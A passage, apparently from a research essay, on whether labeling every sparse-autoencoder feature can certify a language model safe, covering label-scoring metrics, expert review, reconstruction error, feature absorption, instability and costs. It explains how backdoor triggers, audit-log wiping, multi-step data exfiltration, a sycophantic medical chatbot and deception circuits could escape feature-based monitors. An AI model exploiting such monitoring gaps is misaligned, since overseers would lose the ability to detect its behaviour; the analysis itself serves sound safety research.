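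The labels had a precision of 0.64, meaning that a neuron activated in 64 percent of the cases where its label predicted it would. Their recall was 0.50, meaning that they predicted only half of the cases in which a neuron activated. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday. Another activated on "negligible", "minor", "drastic" and "major", but its label covered only the first two.

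Within this group, a label's simulation score had a correlation of only 0.1 with its accuracy on the new test. This is probably partly because every label in the group had scored 0.8 or more, which left a narrow range of scores. But the study also gives an example of how a bad label can get a perfect simulation score. A neuron might activate only on "2000", while its label also covers "2001". If a tester tries both years equally often, the label is wrong half the time. In a simulation test, the passages that activate the neuron most strongly all contain "2000", and the random passages almost never contain "2001", so the mistake goes undetected.

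Some of the measured error comes from vague wording. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". This might include all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza, so a tester has to choose a reading before counting mistakes, and that choice affects the error rate. Other mismatches are errors under any reading, such as Philadelphia under the label "days of the week".

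### Testing what a feature does

All of these tests concern the text that activates a feature. To test a label about a feature's effect, Paulo and colleagues introduced the intervention score. The target model writes one text normally and another with the feature turned up. The scorer then estimates how probable the label $z$ is, given each text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid \text{text with the feature turned up})-\log p(z\mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

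A label scores high if pushing on its feature changes the model's text in a way that makes the label much easier to guess. Labels for features from a trained dictionary scored higher than random labels or labels for features from an untrained dictionary. The test's main weakness is that a strong enough push makes any feature easy to label, because it forces the model into a fixed output. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far the push changes the model's next-token probabilities.

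*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the effects of OpenAI's labeled neurons by copying their activations from one prompt to another. One test used the prompt "The year after 2023 is", with the neurons' activations copied from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons with labels about years carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together made up 27 percent of OpenAI's labels. On most tasks, changing the neurons with the relevant labels had about the same effect as changing randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons by their number labels worked better than chance, but much worse than choosing the neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely. The paper found no single neuron that could change the model's answer alone, so the poor results are partly due to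 using neurons as units and not to the labels.

Features of sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) studied the common practice of finding the features behind a behavior by how their activations vary with it. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by the activation statistics barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

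In a larger test, Guo and colleagues predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the model's output. A simple linear model based on activation patterns got the direction right in 17 to 35 percent of cases. Predictions from the target model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small internal changes, were right in 91 to 97 percent. The activation-based predictions did worse than a coin toss, possibly because the linear model uses only the last token and predicts no change for features that are inactive there.

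Their more general mathematical argument is that ordinary text moves a model's activations only in certain directions, while an intervention can push them in others. Two models could therefore behave identically on all the text in a sample and still respond differently to the same intervention. This applies to any statistic computed from ordinary activations, so it should also apply to detection and fuzzing scores. A label can correctly describe the text that activates a feature, and score highly for it, without giving a reviewer any evidence about what the feature makes the model do.

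### Random networks score well too

A label can also be accurate when the feature has little to do with anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies couldn't predict text, but in many settings the labels for the copies' features got fuzzing scores similar to those for the real models.

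This is probably because a random network still carries some information about its input. A given token always enters the network as the same vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature for, say, the word "bank", and an explainer can label it correctly. When Heap and colleagues replaced the vector with fresh noise each time a token appeared, scores fell to near chance. They also found that features from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The average fuzzing score did not reveal this difference.

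This result is compatible with the low scores that Paulo and colleagues found for an untrained dictionary on a trained model, because Heap and colleagues used a trained dictionary on an untrained model. High scores seem to require a trained dictionary but not necessarily a trained model.

The finding doesn't hold in every case. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that label scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in scores for their smallest models. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers replied that the results were valid but partly due to the labeling method. The commenter was not surprised that sparse autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

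In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested a restricted dictionary on a trained model, Gemma 2 2B. They gave each feature a random starting direction and limited how far training could move it, keeping its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or more. GPT-4o mini then labeled 200 features from this dictionary and 200 from a normal one. A detection test used 50 activating and 50 random passages for each feature. The restricted dictionary scored 0.88 and the normal one 0.90.

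These results do not show that random directions are as good as learned ones. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. A component that size allows substantial learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was also trained. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. The scores also come from a single run. Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that standard measures of autoencoder quality vary more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed, so a difference of 0.02 in either direction may be due to chance.

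The experiment shows that a high label score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common, while reproducing 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43 percent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

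### Three experts check a dictionary

If automatic scores can mislead, people have to check some of the labels themselves. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for doing this across an entire dictionary of 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each labeled every feature, and each label got a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. Llama also did the fuzzing and detection scoring, so it graded its own labels along with the others. The program also measured how far the three labeling models agreed.

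Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability used the program separately. First, they compared pairs of similar features to find those that split one concept arbitrarily. Next, they judged whether the labels of each remaining feature matched the passages that activated it. Finally, for features whose labels didn't match, they decided whether the labels had missed a pattern or the passages had none. At each stage, each researcher judged a few dozen examples by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgments sorted the rest of the dictionary.

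Each expert spent about two hours on the work. They made 138, 167 and 168 judgments by hand, at roughly half a minute to a minute each. The experts directly assigned the final category for only 88, 85 and 106 features, about half a percent of the dictionary. The table gives the results after the classifier sorted the rest.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
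| Noisy: no coherent pattern in the passages | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Labels missed the context, such as topic or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Labels missed a surface pattern, such as a prefix | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

By these estimates, only about half of the features have an adequate label. For most of the rest, the experts saw no pattern to describe, and they attributed this to the dictionary rather than the explainers. All three explainers missed a visible pattern in another 5 to 9 percent of features, or about 800 to 1,400. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the autoencoder would help more than improving the explainers' instructions.

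The noisy category may be too large, because the experts saw only a sample of 20 activating passages per feature and not the feature's effect on the output. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, and features best described by their effect on the output, might belong in a category of their own. For example, the feature that made Gemma produce words about reputation could look like noise to someone reading only the passages that activate it.

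To check the experts, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorized by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors categorized these features independently, and the author then settled each category, consulting Claude's reasons. This took about eight hours. The researchers compared each set of results with the reference using macro-F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that averages accuracy over the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

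The experts' hand judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Together, each expert's judgments and their extensions scored about 0.4, barely above the 0.36 of a fully automatic method that used fixed score thresholds. When Kim and colleagues pooled all three experts' results, the score rose to 0.62, mostly because hand judgments replaced the classifier's guesses. The program chose ambiguous cases for the experts to judge, so the reference set contains many difficult features, and the classifier may do better on the rest of the dictionary. But the classifier still produced more than 99 percent of the final categories behind each column in the table.

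The automatic method made more dangerous mistakes than the experts did. It classified 58 percent of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10 percent as noisy, whereas the experts correctly identified 67 to 87 percent. This comparison may make the experts look better than they were, because the automatic method accepted any feature with an average score above 0.35, even though guessing would score 0.5, and a stricter threshold would presumably have caught more noisy features. The experts made little use of the scores, and one ignored them, saying they reflected how ambiguous the passages were and not whether the label was right.

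The study covers one layer of one model, and three experts are too few to establish how reliable such reviews are in general. The experts' agreement was only moderate to substantial, and they differed mainly in how strictly they judged whether a feature was well explained. Seeing the explainers' labels could also sway them. One expert read the points on which the explainers agreed before looking at the passages and reversed three earlier decisions as a result, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring. Because the reference set reflects one author's reading of the categories, a score of 0.62 measures agreement with that author rather than with known correct answers.

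### The errors that matter for safety

These scores count every mistake equally, but mistakes have different consequences in a safety review. If a harmless feature gets an alarming label, the reviewer wastes time on it. If a dangerous feature gets a vague label, such as "various technical terms", a careful reviewer can see that the label is too vague to rule out danger and flag the feature. If the dangerous feature gets a specific and harmless label, the reviewer has no reason to look again.

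Detection scores are poor at catching labels that make a dangerous feature sound harmless. Suppose a feature is active only on instructions for making nerve agents, and the explainer labels it "chemistry". The label would get a nearly perfect detection score, because it fits every activating passage and few random passages are about chemistry. The label "various technical terms" would score much worse, although it would be safer for the review.

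A label's score also barely changes when the label misses a rare dangerous case, such as the nerve-agent instructions that occasionally activate the feature labeled "chemistry homework". Suppose those instructions make up 1 in 100 of the passages that activate the feature. A random sample of 100 activating passages has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. If the sample includes one and the scorer gets it wrong, the score on a balanced test of 200 passages falls by half a percentage point.

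A vague or low-scoring label is safe only if reviewers treat the feature as unresolved. Under the strict standard in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a single feature with unknown behavior makes a model unsafe. Experts in *DECODE* estimated that more than 7,000 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B have no recognizable pattern. The model would therefore fail that standard, which is discouraging, but reviewers would at least know where to look.

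Testers can look for harmless labels on dangerous features by writing dangerous passages close to the label's subject and checking whether they activate the feature. For a feature labeled "chemistry", they could compare a homework problem with a nerve-agent recipe. If only the recipe activates the feature, the label hides a danger, which is the most serious kind of error. But this test covers only dangers that someone has thought to write down, and the appeal of labeling every feature was that it would also catch dangers nobody had thought of.

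## What a fully labeled dictionary leaves out

Even if every label in a dictionary were right and a reviewer had read them all, the conclusion that the model contains nothing dangerous would still depend on the dictionary being complete, which is the first of the three premises of full enumeration. Some of the model's activity may not correspond to any feature, and the dictionary's features may be only one of many possible ways to divide up the rest.

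### The part that no feature describes

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a model's activations exactly. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones:

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

Whatever the model represents in $e$ has no feature, so it gets no label and nobody reviews it.

This error shrinks slowly as dictionaries grow. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The mean squared error was 2.72 with 768 features and 1.21 with 49,152, so making the dictionary 64 times as large removed a little over half of the error. The first doubling cut the error by 18 percent and the last by 9 percent.

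Leask and colleagues also ran the model on the rebuilt activations and measured how well it still predicted text. On their scale, 1 means no loss of accuracy and 0 means the accuracy left after replacing the layer's activations with their average. The dictionary with 49,152 features scored 0.967, so most of what the layer contributes to predicting ordinary text survived. But the score is an average and doesn't show what was in the missing part.

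Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. If a dictionary simply lacks some features, the error should consist largely of those features' directions, and a linear formula should predict much of it from the original activations. Their formula predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15 to 72 percent across dictionaries. Larger dictionaries left less of this predictable error, as expected if they were picking up missing features.

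The unpredictable part of the error, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on this part alone, the reconstructions were worse and the features harder to interpret. The model still used this part, since removing it harmed predictions in proportion to its size. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not eliminate the error. Better methods might reduce it, and Engels and colleagues removed some of it by using the dictionaries of earlier layers.

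They also found that large dictionaries had their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as small ones. A reviewer can therefore find out which passages a dictionary describes badly, even without knowing what the description leaves out.

### Why rare concepts get no feature

Training an autoencoder reduces its average error over a body of text, so when the number of features is limited, training will favor common concepts over rare ones. Suppose one concept occurs in 1 of every 1,000 tokens and another in 1 of every 100 million. If a feature for either would remove the same amount of error each time it is active, the feature for the common concept reduces the average error 100,000 times as much. The rare concept would also appear only about three times in the 300 million tokens that Leask and colleagues used for each GPT-2 dictionary, which gives the autoencoder little to learn from.

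The best-known evidence for such gaps comes from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues. The model could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the study's largest dictionary, with over 33 million features, had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. In groups such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, items that appeared more frequently were more likely to have a feature.

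Leask and colleagues later developed a test for whether a larger dictionary contains new information. They add one of its features to a smaller dictionary and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered the concept, and the reconstruction now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so for most features they used a shortcut and treated a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

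By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary were missing from the dictionary half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Even a common phrase can therefore lack a feature in a small dictionary.

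A backdoor trigger is an extreme case of a rare concept. If an attacker chooses a trigger that appears nowhere in the autoencoder's training text, nothing in training would lead the autoencoder to learn a feature for it. The trigger might still activate other features or produce an unusually large error, but a reviewer reading the labels would not find an entry for it.

### Splitting and absorption

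Increasing the size of a dictionary also changes the features it already had. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary it split into three, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. All four labels are right, but a reviewer worried about hidden messages would learn more from the last one than from the original. The experts in *DECODE* found few arbitrary splits, but they looked within one dictionary and did not compare dictionaries of different sizes.

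Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each color and one for each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. Training penalizes feature activity, so it favors the nine combinations even though the six features are more basic.

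To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It approximated each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so these parts leave out much of what distinguishes the features.

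In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. Suppose the general feature is "disabling something that watches for trouble", and the model represents this concept as the direction (1, 0). Wiping an audit log is a special case, which the model marks by adding (0, 1), so its activations in that case are (1, 1).

An autoencoder could learn these two directions. Both features would be active at strength 1 when the model wipes a log, for a total activity of 2. It could instead give the specific feature the direction (0.71, 0.71). That feature alone, at strength 1.41, rebuilds (1, 1). The encoder can keep the general feature at zero by subtracting the second activation from the first. The reconstruction is equally good and the total activity is lower, so the sparsity penalty favors this solution.

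The general feature now has an exception that nobody would guess from its label. Someone using that feature to monitor the model would see no activity when the model wiped an audit log. A reviewer who read the whole dictionary would still find the feature for wiping audit logs, so absorption is a bigger problem for monitoring and targeted audits than for full enumeration.

More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

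### What "every feature" refers to

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries trained on different amounts of data contain the same features. They counted a feature as reproduced only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the 500-million-token dictionary, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The table shows the results for two types of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B.

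| Training tokens | Features reproduced, BatchTopK autoencoder | Features reproduced, ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were already close to those of the 500-million-token dictionaries. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the activations about equally well and still have mostly different features. Agreement for the BatchTopK autoencoder at 50 million tokens rose to 83 percent under a looser match that ignored how similar the directions were. But such matches can mean little, since one paired a feature for cancer and other medical topics with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

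The agreement between fully independent runs may be lower. In two of the three example pairs in Ghosh and colleagues' paper, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which suggests that both runs started from the same random weights. They cite Paulo and Belrose, who changed only the random seed that sets these weights and got substantially different features from the same data.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to worry less about features that change from seed to seed. The features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns, and each has little effect. The unstable features also lie in the same few regions of activation space from run to run, so the autoencoders seem to be dividing up the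 same structure differently. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several seeds to build dictionaries that were more stable and explained as much of the activations as before.

This is reassuring about a model's ordinary behavior, but less so for a safety review. A feature that decides the output on one token in ten million has almost no effect on average, even if its effect on that token is serious. A rare danger is therefore likely to be found among the rare, unstable features. Pooling features from runs with different seeds makes the list more repeatable, but it can't add a concept that every run misses.

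The claim "we checked every feature" can be taken literally only if the features are what Leask and colleagues call canonical: unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their results suggest that the features in the dictionaries they studied are not canonical, but they tested only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They are also unsure whether canonical features exist at all. In practice, "every feature" means every feature that an autoencoder of one type and size learned from one sample of text and one random starting point.

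### Dangerous combinations of harmless features

*Critiques of Interpretability* argues that risk often lies in high-level behavior, which individually harmless features could produce together. Even a complete list of labeled features would not answer this objection. How serious the objection is depends on the danger in question.

Some dangers should still show up in single features. Detailed knowledge of a nerve agent might have its own feature, and so might a backdoor trigger if it occurs often enough in the training text. If a feature pushes the model toward insults, its output label should show this.

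To catch other dangers, the reviewer would need to see how features are connected. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical monitor that stops a model when features for explosives activate features for potassium nitrate, which then influence the next token. Potassium nitrate is also a fertilizer and a food preservative, so a feature for it is harmless by itself. The connection is the warning sign, and it appears in a circuit but not in a list of labels.

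Barez and colleagues also describe a medical chatbot whose user has fainted. It recommends going to a hospital, the user objects that it was probably just stress, and the chatbot agrees. A good medical chatbot needs features for the user's opinion, for medical risk and for agreement. The fault in this one is that agreement outweighs risk, and the simplest way to find it is to test how the chatbot behaves when users object.

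Features are even less informative about plans that take many steps. Suppose an AI agent copies a password file while making a backup, then uploads a folder an hour later. Both actions could involve only ordinary features, because a feature describes the model's activations on one token at a time. A reviewer would need a record of the agent's behavior to connect the two.

Listing combinations of features instead is impractical, because the roughly 11.7 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary form about 68 trillion pairs, and a danger may involve more than two features. It helps a little that a combination that occurs often may get its own feature, as the blue square did. But a rare combination is as likely to be missing from the dictionary as any other rare concept.

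### The case for complete decomposition

Some researchers still aim to explain a model completely. Engels and colleagues describe this goal as recovering both a network's variables, which are its features, and the programs, or circuits, that operate on them. A complete explanation would answer the objection about combinations, because a dangerous combination would appear as a circuit even if each of its features were harmless.

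Supporters can also point to signs that present failures come from the tools. Part of the reconstruction error looks like features that larger dictionaries would learn, and unstable features fall in stable regions. Another approach is to change the model. Barez and colleagues review methods that train networks with sparse weights or features so that the networks are easier to take apart. This could remove the need for a separate dictionary, but developers would have to build their models that way from the start.

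It would still be hard to know when an explanation was complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects, such as adding hours on a clock. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of the algorithm these networks had learned. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. A mistaken claim of completeness would be harder to detect in a language model, which is vastly larger.

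Barez and colleagues also report the argument that complete understanding may be the wrong goal, because partial understanding with strong behavioral safeguards may be safe enough for most uses. This approach is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot, but it lacks the guarantee about worst-case behavior that made full enumeration attractive.

### Reporting how much of a model was examined

A partial review can do harm if people treat it as complete. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computation and announces that it found no deception circuit, though one could be in the other 70 percent. In another of their examples, a team fine-tunes a model for safety and then examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behavior. The team finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model is safer. But its selection left out features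 with harmless descriptions, which can also contribute to deception.

A check of a thousand features can leave out nearly all of a large dictionary. It would cover 6 percent of a dictionary with 16,384 features, but less than 0.01 percent of the live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary.

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state what fraction of the behaviors, features or computation they examined, and with which tools, and to limit their conclusions accordingly. For example, a team could report that it found no deception circuit among the parts and connections with the top 10 percent of attribution scores (estimates of influence on the output), rather than claiming that no such circuit exists.

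This is good advice, but a fraction can mislead if readers don't know what it is a fraction of. A team that reviewed every live feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary could truthfully report reviewing 100 percent of features, even though it had covered only one layer and found no feature for about 40 percent of London's boroughs. The team should also report which layers it covered and how large the reconstruction error was. Nobody knows how to measure a model's total computation, though Barez and colleagues assume in their 30 percent example that someone can.

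Barez and colleagues add that a dictionary may rebuild a model's activations by a different method from the one the model uses. A team that finds no deception mechanism in the dictionary therefore can't conclude that the model has none.

### Whether a certificate can close the gap

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use statistics to certify how well a dictionary preserves a model's predictions. Their certificate is an upper limit on the model's average next-token loss, calculated from how the model performs when it runs on the dictionary's reconstruction:

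$$R(M)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\hat\epsilon+\Delta\,\hat\eta+\text{sampling margin}$$

$R(M)$ is the model's true average loss on a given kind of text. $\hat R(h)$ is the measured loss when the model runs on the reconstruction, using only features that were active in an earlier sample of text. $\hat\epsilon$ is the average change in loss that reconstruction causes. $\hat\eta$ is the share of test inputs that activate a feature outside the earlier sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss on one input.

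For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 test inputs, the four terms are about 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, which gives a limit of 7.9 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is about 17 bits. This standard is very lenient, since the model's measured loss is 5.3 bits. At the four layers they tested between 4 and 16, no number of test inputs would have been enough for the certificate to meet it. At layer 8, the model running on the reconstruction almost never predicted the same top token as the original. Some of this damage may have occurred because they kept only the 64 strongest features, a rule the autoencoders were not necessarily trained to follow.

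The certificate is useful for finding layers where a dictionary badly distorts the model, but it can't show that no dangerous feature is missing. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million. Even if the reconstruction changed the loss on that input by the maximum of 17 bits, the average would change by only 0.000017 bits, far less than the 0.9 bits the certificate for layer 30 allows. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal present the certificate only as a test of predictive accuracy and make no claim about what individual features mean.

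One quantity used in the certificate, $\hat\eta$, could be more useful to reviewers than the certificate itself. In Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's sample of 280,000 tokens, 97.8 percent of the Llama dictionary's features activated at least once, yet 24.7 percent of the test inputs activated at least one of the remaining features. With 2.24 million tokens, 99.7 percent of the features activated, and the share of test inputs that activated any of the rest fell to 0.3 percent.

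A review team could calculate the same figure for the features it has checked, to see how often the model uses an unreviewed one. In this dictionary, a team that had checked nearly 98 percent of the features could still find an unreviewed one active in a quarter of inputs. The figure covers only what is in the dictionary, so the team would also have to report the reconstruction error.

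## The cost of labeling and reviewing every feature

A developer that accepts the gaps in its dictionaries still has to pay to label and review the features they contain. Labeling costs far less than most people would guess, but finding out which alarming labels describe a real danger is expensive.

### The price of a label

In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about \$1,300 with Llama 3.1 (roughly \$0.0009 per feature), \$8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (\$0.006) and \$200,000 with earlier methods (\$0.13).

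These totals probably include some testing. Writing a label took about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens, and testing it on five passages took another 778 and 12. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the labels alone would have cost \$5,100, and the labels and tests together \$8,900, which is close to the estimate. Testing also made up most of the cost of the earlier methods. At the same prices, simulation scoring would have cost about \$144,000.

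The same token counts give a price for newer models. The rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* for Claude Opus 5.5 are \$4 per million tokens of input and \$20 per million of output, with a 50 percent discount for batch jobs, which do not need immediate answers. A label and a five-passage test then cost

$$\frac{1{,}742\times \$2+42\times \$10}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx \$0.0039$$

The table scales each price to larger numbers of features. The last three rows use batch prices.

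| Model or method | Per feature | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, 2024 | \$0.13 | \$1.3 million | \$13 million | \$133 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | \$0.006 | \$57,000 | \$570,000 | \$5.7 million |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | \$0.0009 | \$8,700 | \$87,000 | \$870,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | \$0.008 | \$78,000 | \$780,000 | \$7.8 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$0.004 | \$39,000 | \$390,000 | \$3.9 million |
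| Claude Haiku 5.5 | \$0.0001 | \$980 | \$9,800 | \$98,000 |

These figures are rough because models divide text into tokens differently, and a model that reasons at length before answering produces more output. The cheapest model may well be good enough, since larger models have written only slightly better labels from the same passages.

All three sizes are realistic. Dictionaries of 131,072 features at three locations in each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers would contain 16.5 million features in total. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 33.6 million features for a single layer, so dictionaries of that size for 30 layers would total about a billion.

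### What the estimate leaves out

Testing labels properly costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labeling a million features costs \$200. Scoring those labels with Llama 70B on 100 passages each would cost about \$6,800 for fuzzing and \$5,900 for detection, together about 63 times the cost of labeling. Embedding scores cost about \$500 per million features. Paulo and colleagues suggest using them for a rough first sort, although these scores agreed least with human ratings.

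Even 100 passages are too few to show that the label of a rarely active feature is specific enough. A tester would need about 30,000 non-activating passages, with no mistakes on any of them, to show with 95 percent confidence that the label's error rate on such passages is below 1 in 10,000. Detection on that scale for ten million features would cost about \$2.7 million with Haiku 5.5 and \$109 million with Opus 5.5. Caching, a discount on text that repeats from one request to the next, could cut those costs by more than half.

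Agents that run their own experiments cost more than one-shot labeling. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured \$0.0061 per feature for InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini, against \$0.0002 for a one-shot label. They project about \$0.12 with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. But the same projection gives only \$0.0019 for GPT-4o mini, less than a third of what they measured, so the real figure for GPT-5.4 may be closer to \$0.40. Checking ten million features would then cost \$61,000 with GPT-4o mini and perhaps \$4 million with GPT-5.4. At nearly three minutes per feature, a thousand copies of the agent would need about 20 days. DAFI, a more thorough agent, uses 760,000 tokens per feature. With Opus 5.5, it would cost \$3 per feature, or \$30 million for ten million features, even if all those tokens were billed as input.

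Someone has to train the dictionaries before labeling can start. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that their method used orders of magnitude less compute than training the original models. That no longer holds when the dictionaries cover a whole model. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Google DeepMind (2024) said this took about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The set includes dictionaries of several sizes for research, so a review that needed only one per location would take less compute. If training a model cost \$100 million (an invented figure), 15 percent of that would be \$15 million, or about 19 times the price of labeling 100 million features with the most expensive current model in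 the table.

Storage adds to the expense, because autoencoders train on activations, which take up far more space than the text that produced them. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for eight billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes at each location in the model. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes in total, because storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced a newer set of tools for models of up to 27 billion parameters, reports storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much.

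Dictionaries that span several layers help researchers trace circuits, but they take even more resources to train. In the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Computation would grow the same way, but they used a more efficient method that kept its growth roughly linear. They trained dictionaries spanning every layer only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

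Most of this work has to be repeated for each new model. McDougall and colleagues saved time on the chat versions of Gemma 3 by starting from the dictionaries of the corresponding base models and adjusting them on chat data, instead of starting over. For the base models, they had to train new dictionaries, even though Gemma 2 already had a full set.

### Ten million features and a hundred dangers

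Reading the labels is the cheapest step. Ten million labels of 30 tokens each come to 300 million tokens, which Opus 5.5 could read for about \$1,200 at its standard price. Investigating the features it flags would cost more.

Suppose a model has ten million features, of which 100 are dangerous. Labels reveal the danger in 80 percent of the dangerous features, and the reviewer flags all of those. The reviewer also mistakenly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless features. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

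One pass through the dictionary flags 80 dangerous features and misses 20. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 126 flagged features is dangerous.

To catch the missing 20, the developer could label and review everything again, and follow up any feature that gets a flag in any pass. If the passes make their mistakes independently, then after $k$ passes the expected numbers are

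$$\text{misses}=100\times 0.2^{k},\qquad \text{false flags}\approx 10{,}000{,}000\times\left(1-0.999^{k}\right)$$

Three passes therefore produce an average of 0.8 misses and about 30,000 false flags, which still leaves a 55 percent chance of missing at least one dangerous feature. Six passes would cut that chance to below 1 percent but would raise false flags to about 60,000.

The developer could instead require two of the three passes to agree before following up on a flag. This nearly eliminates the false flags but misses more of the dangerous features.

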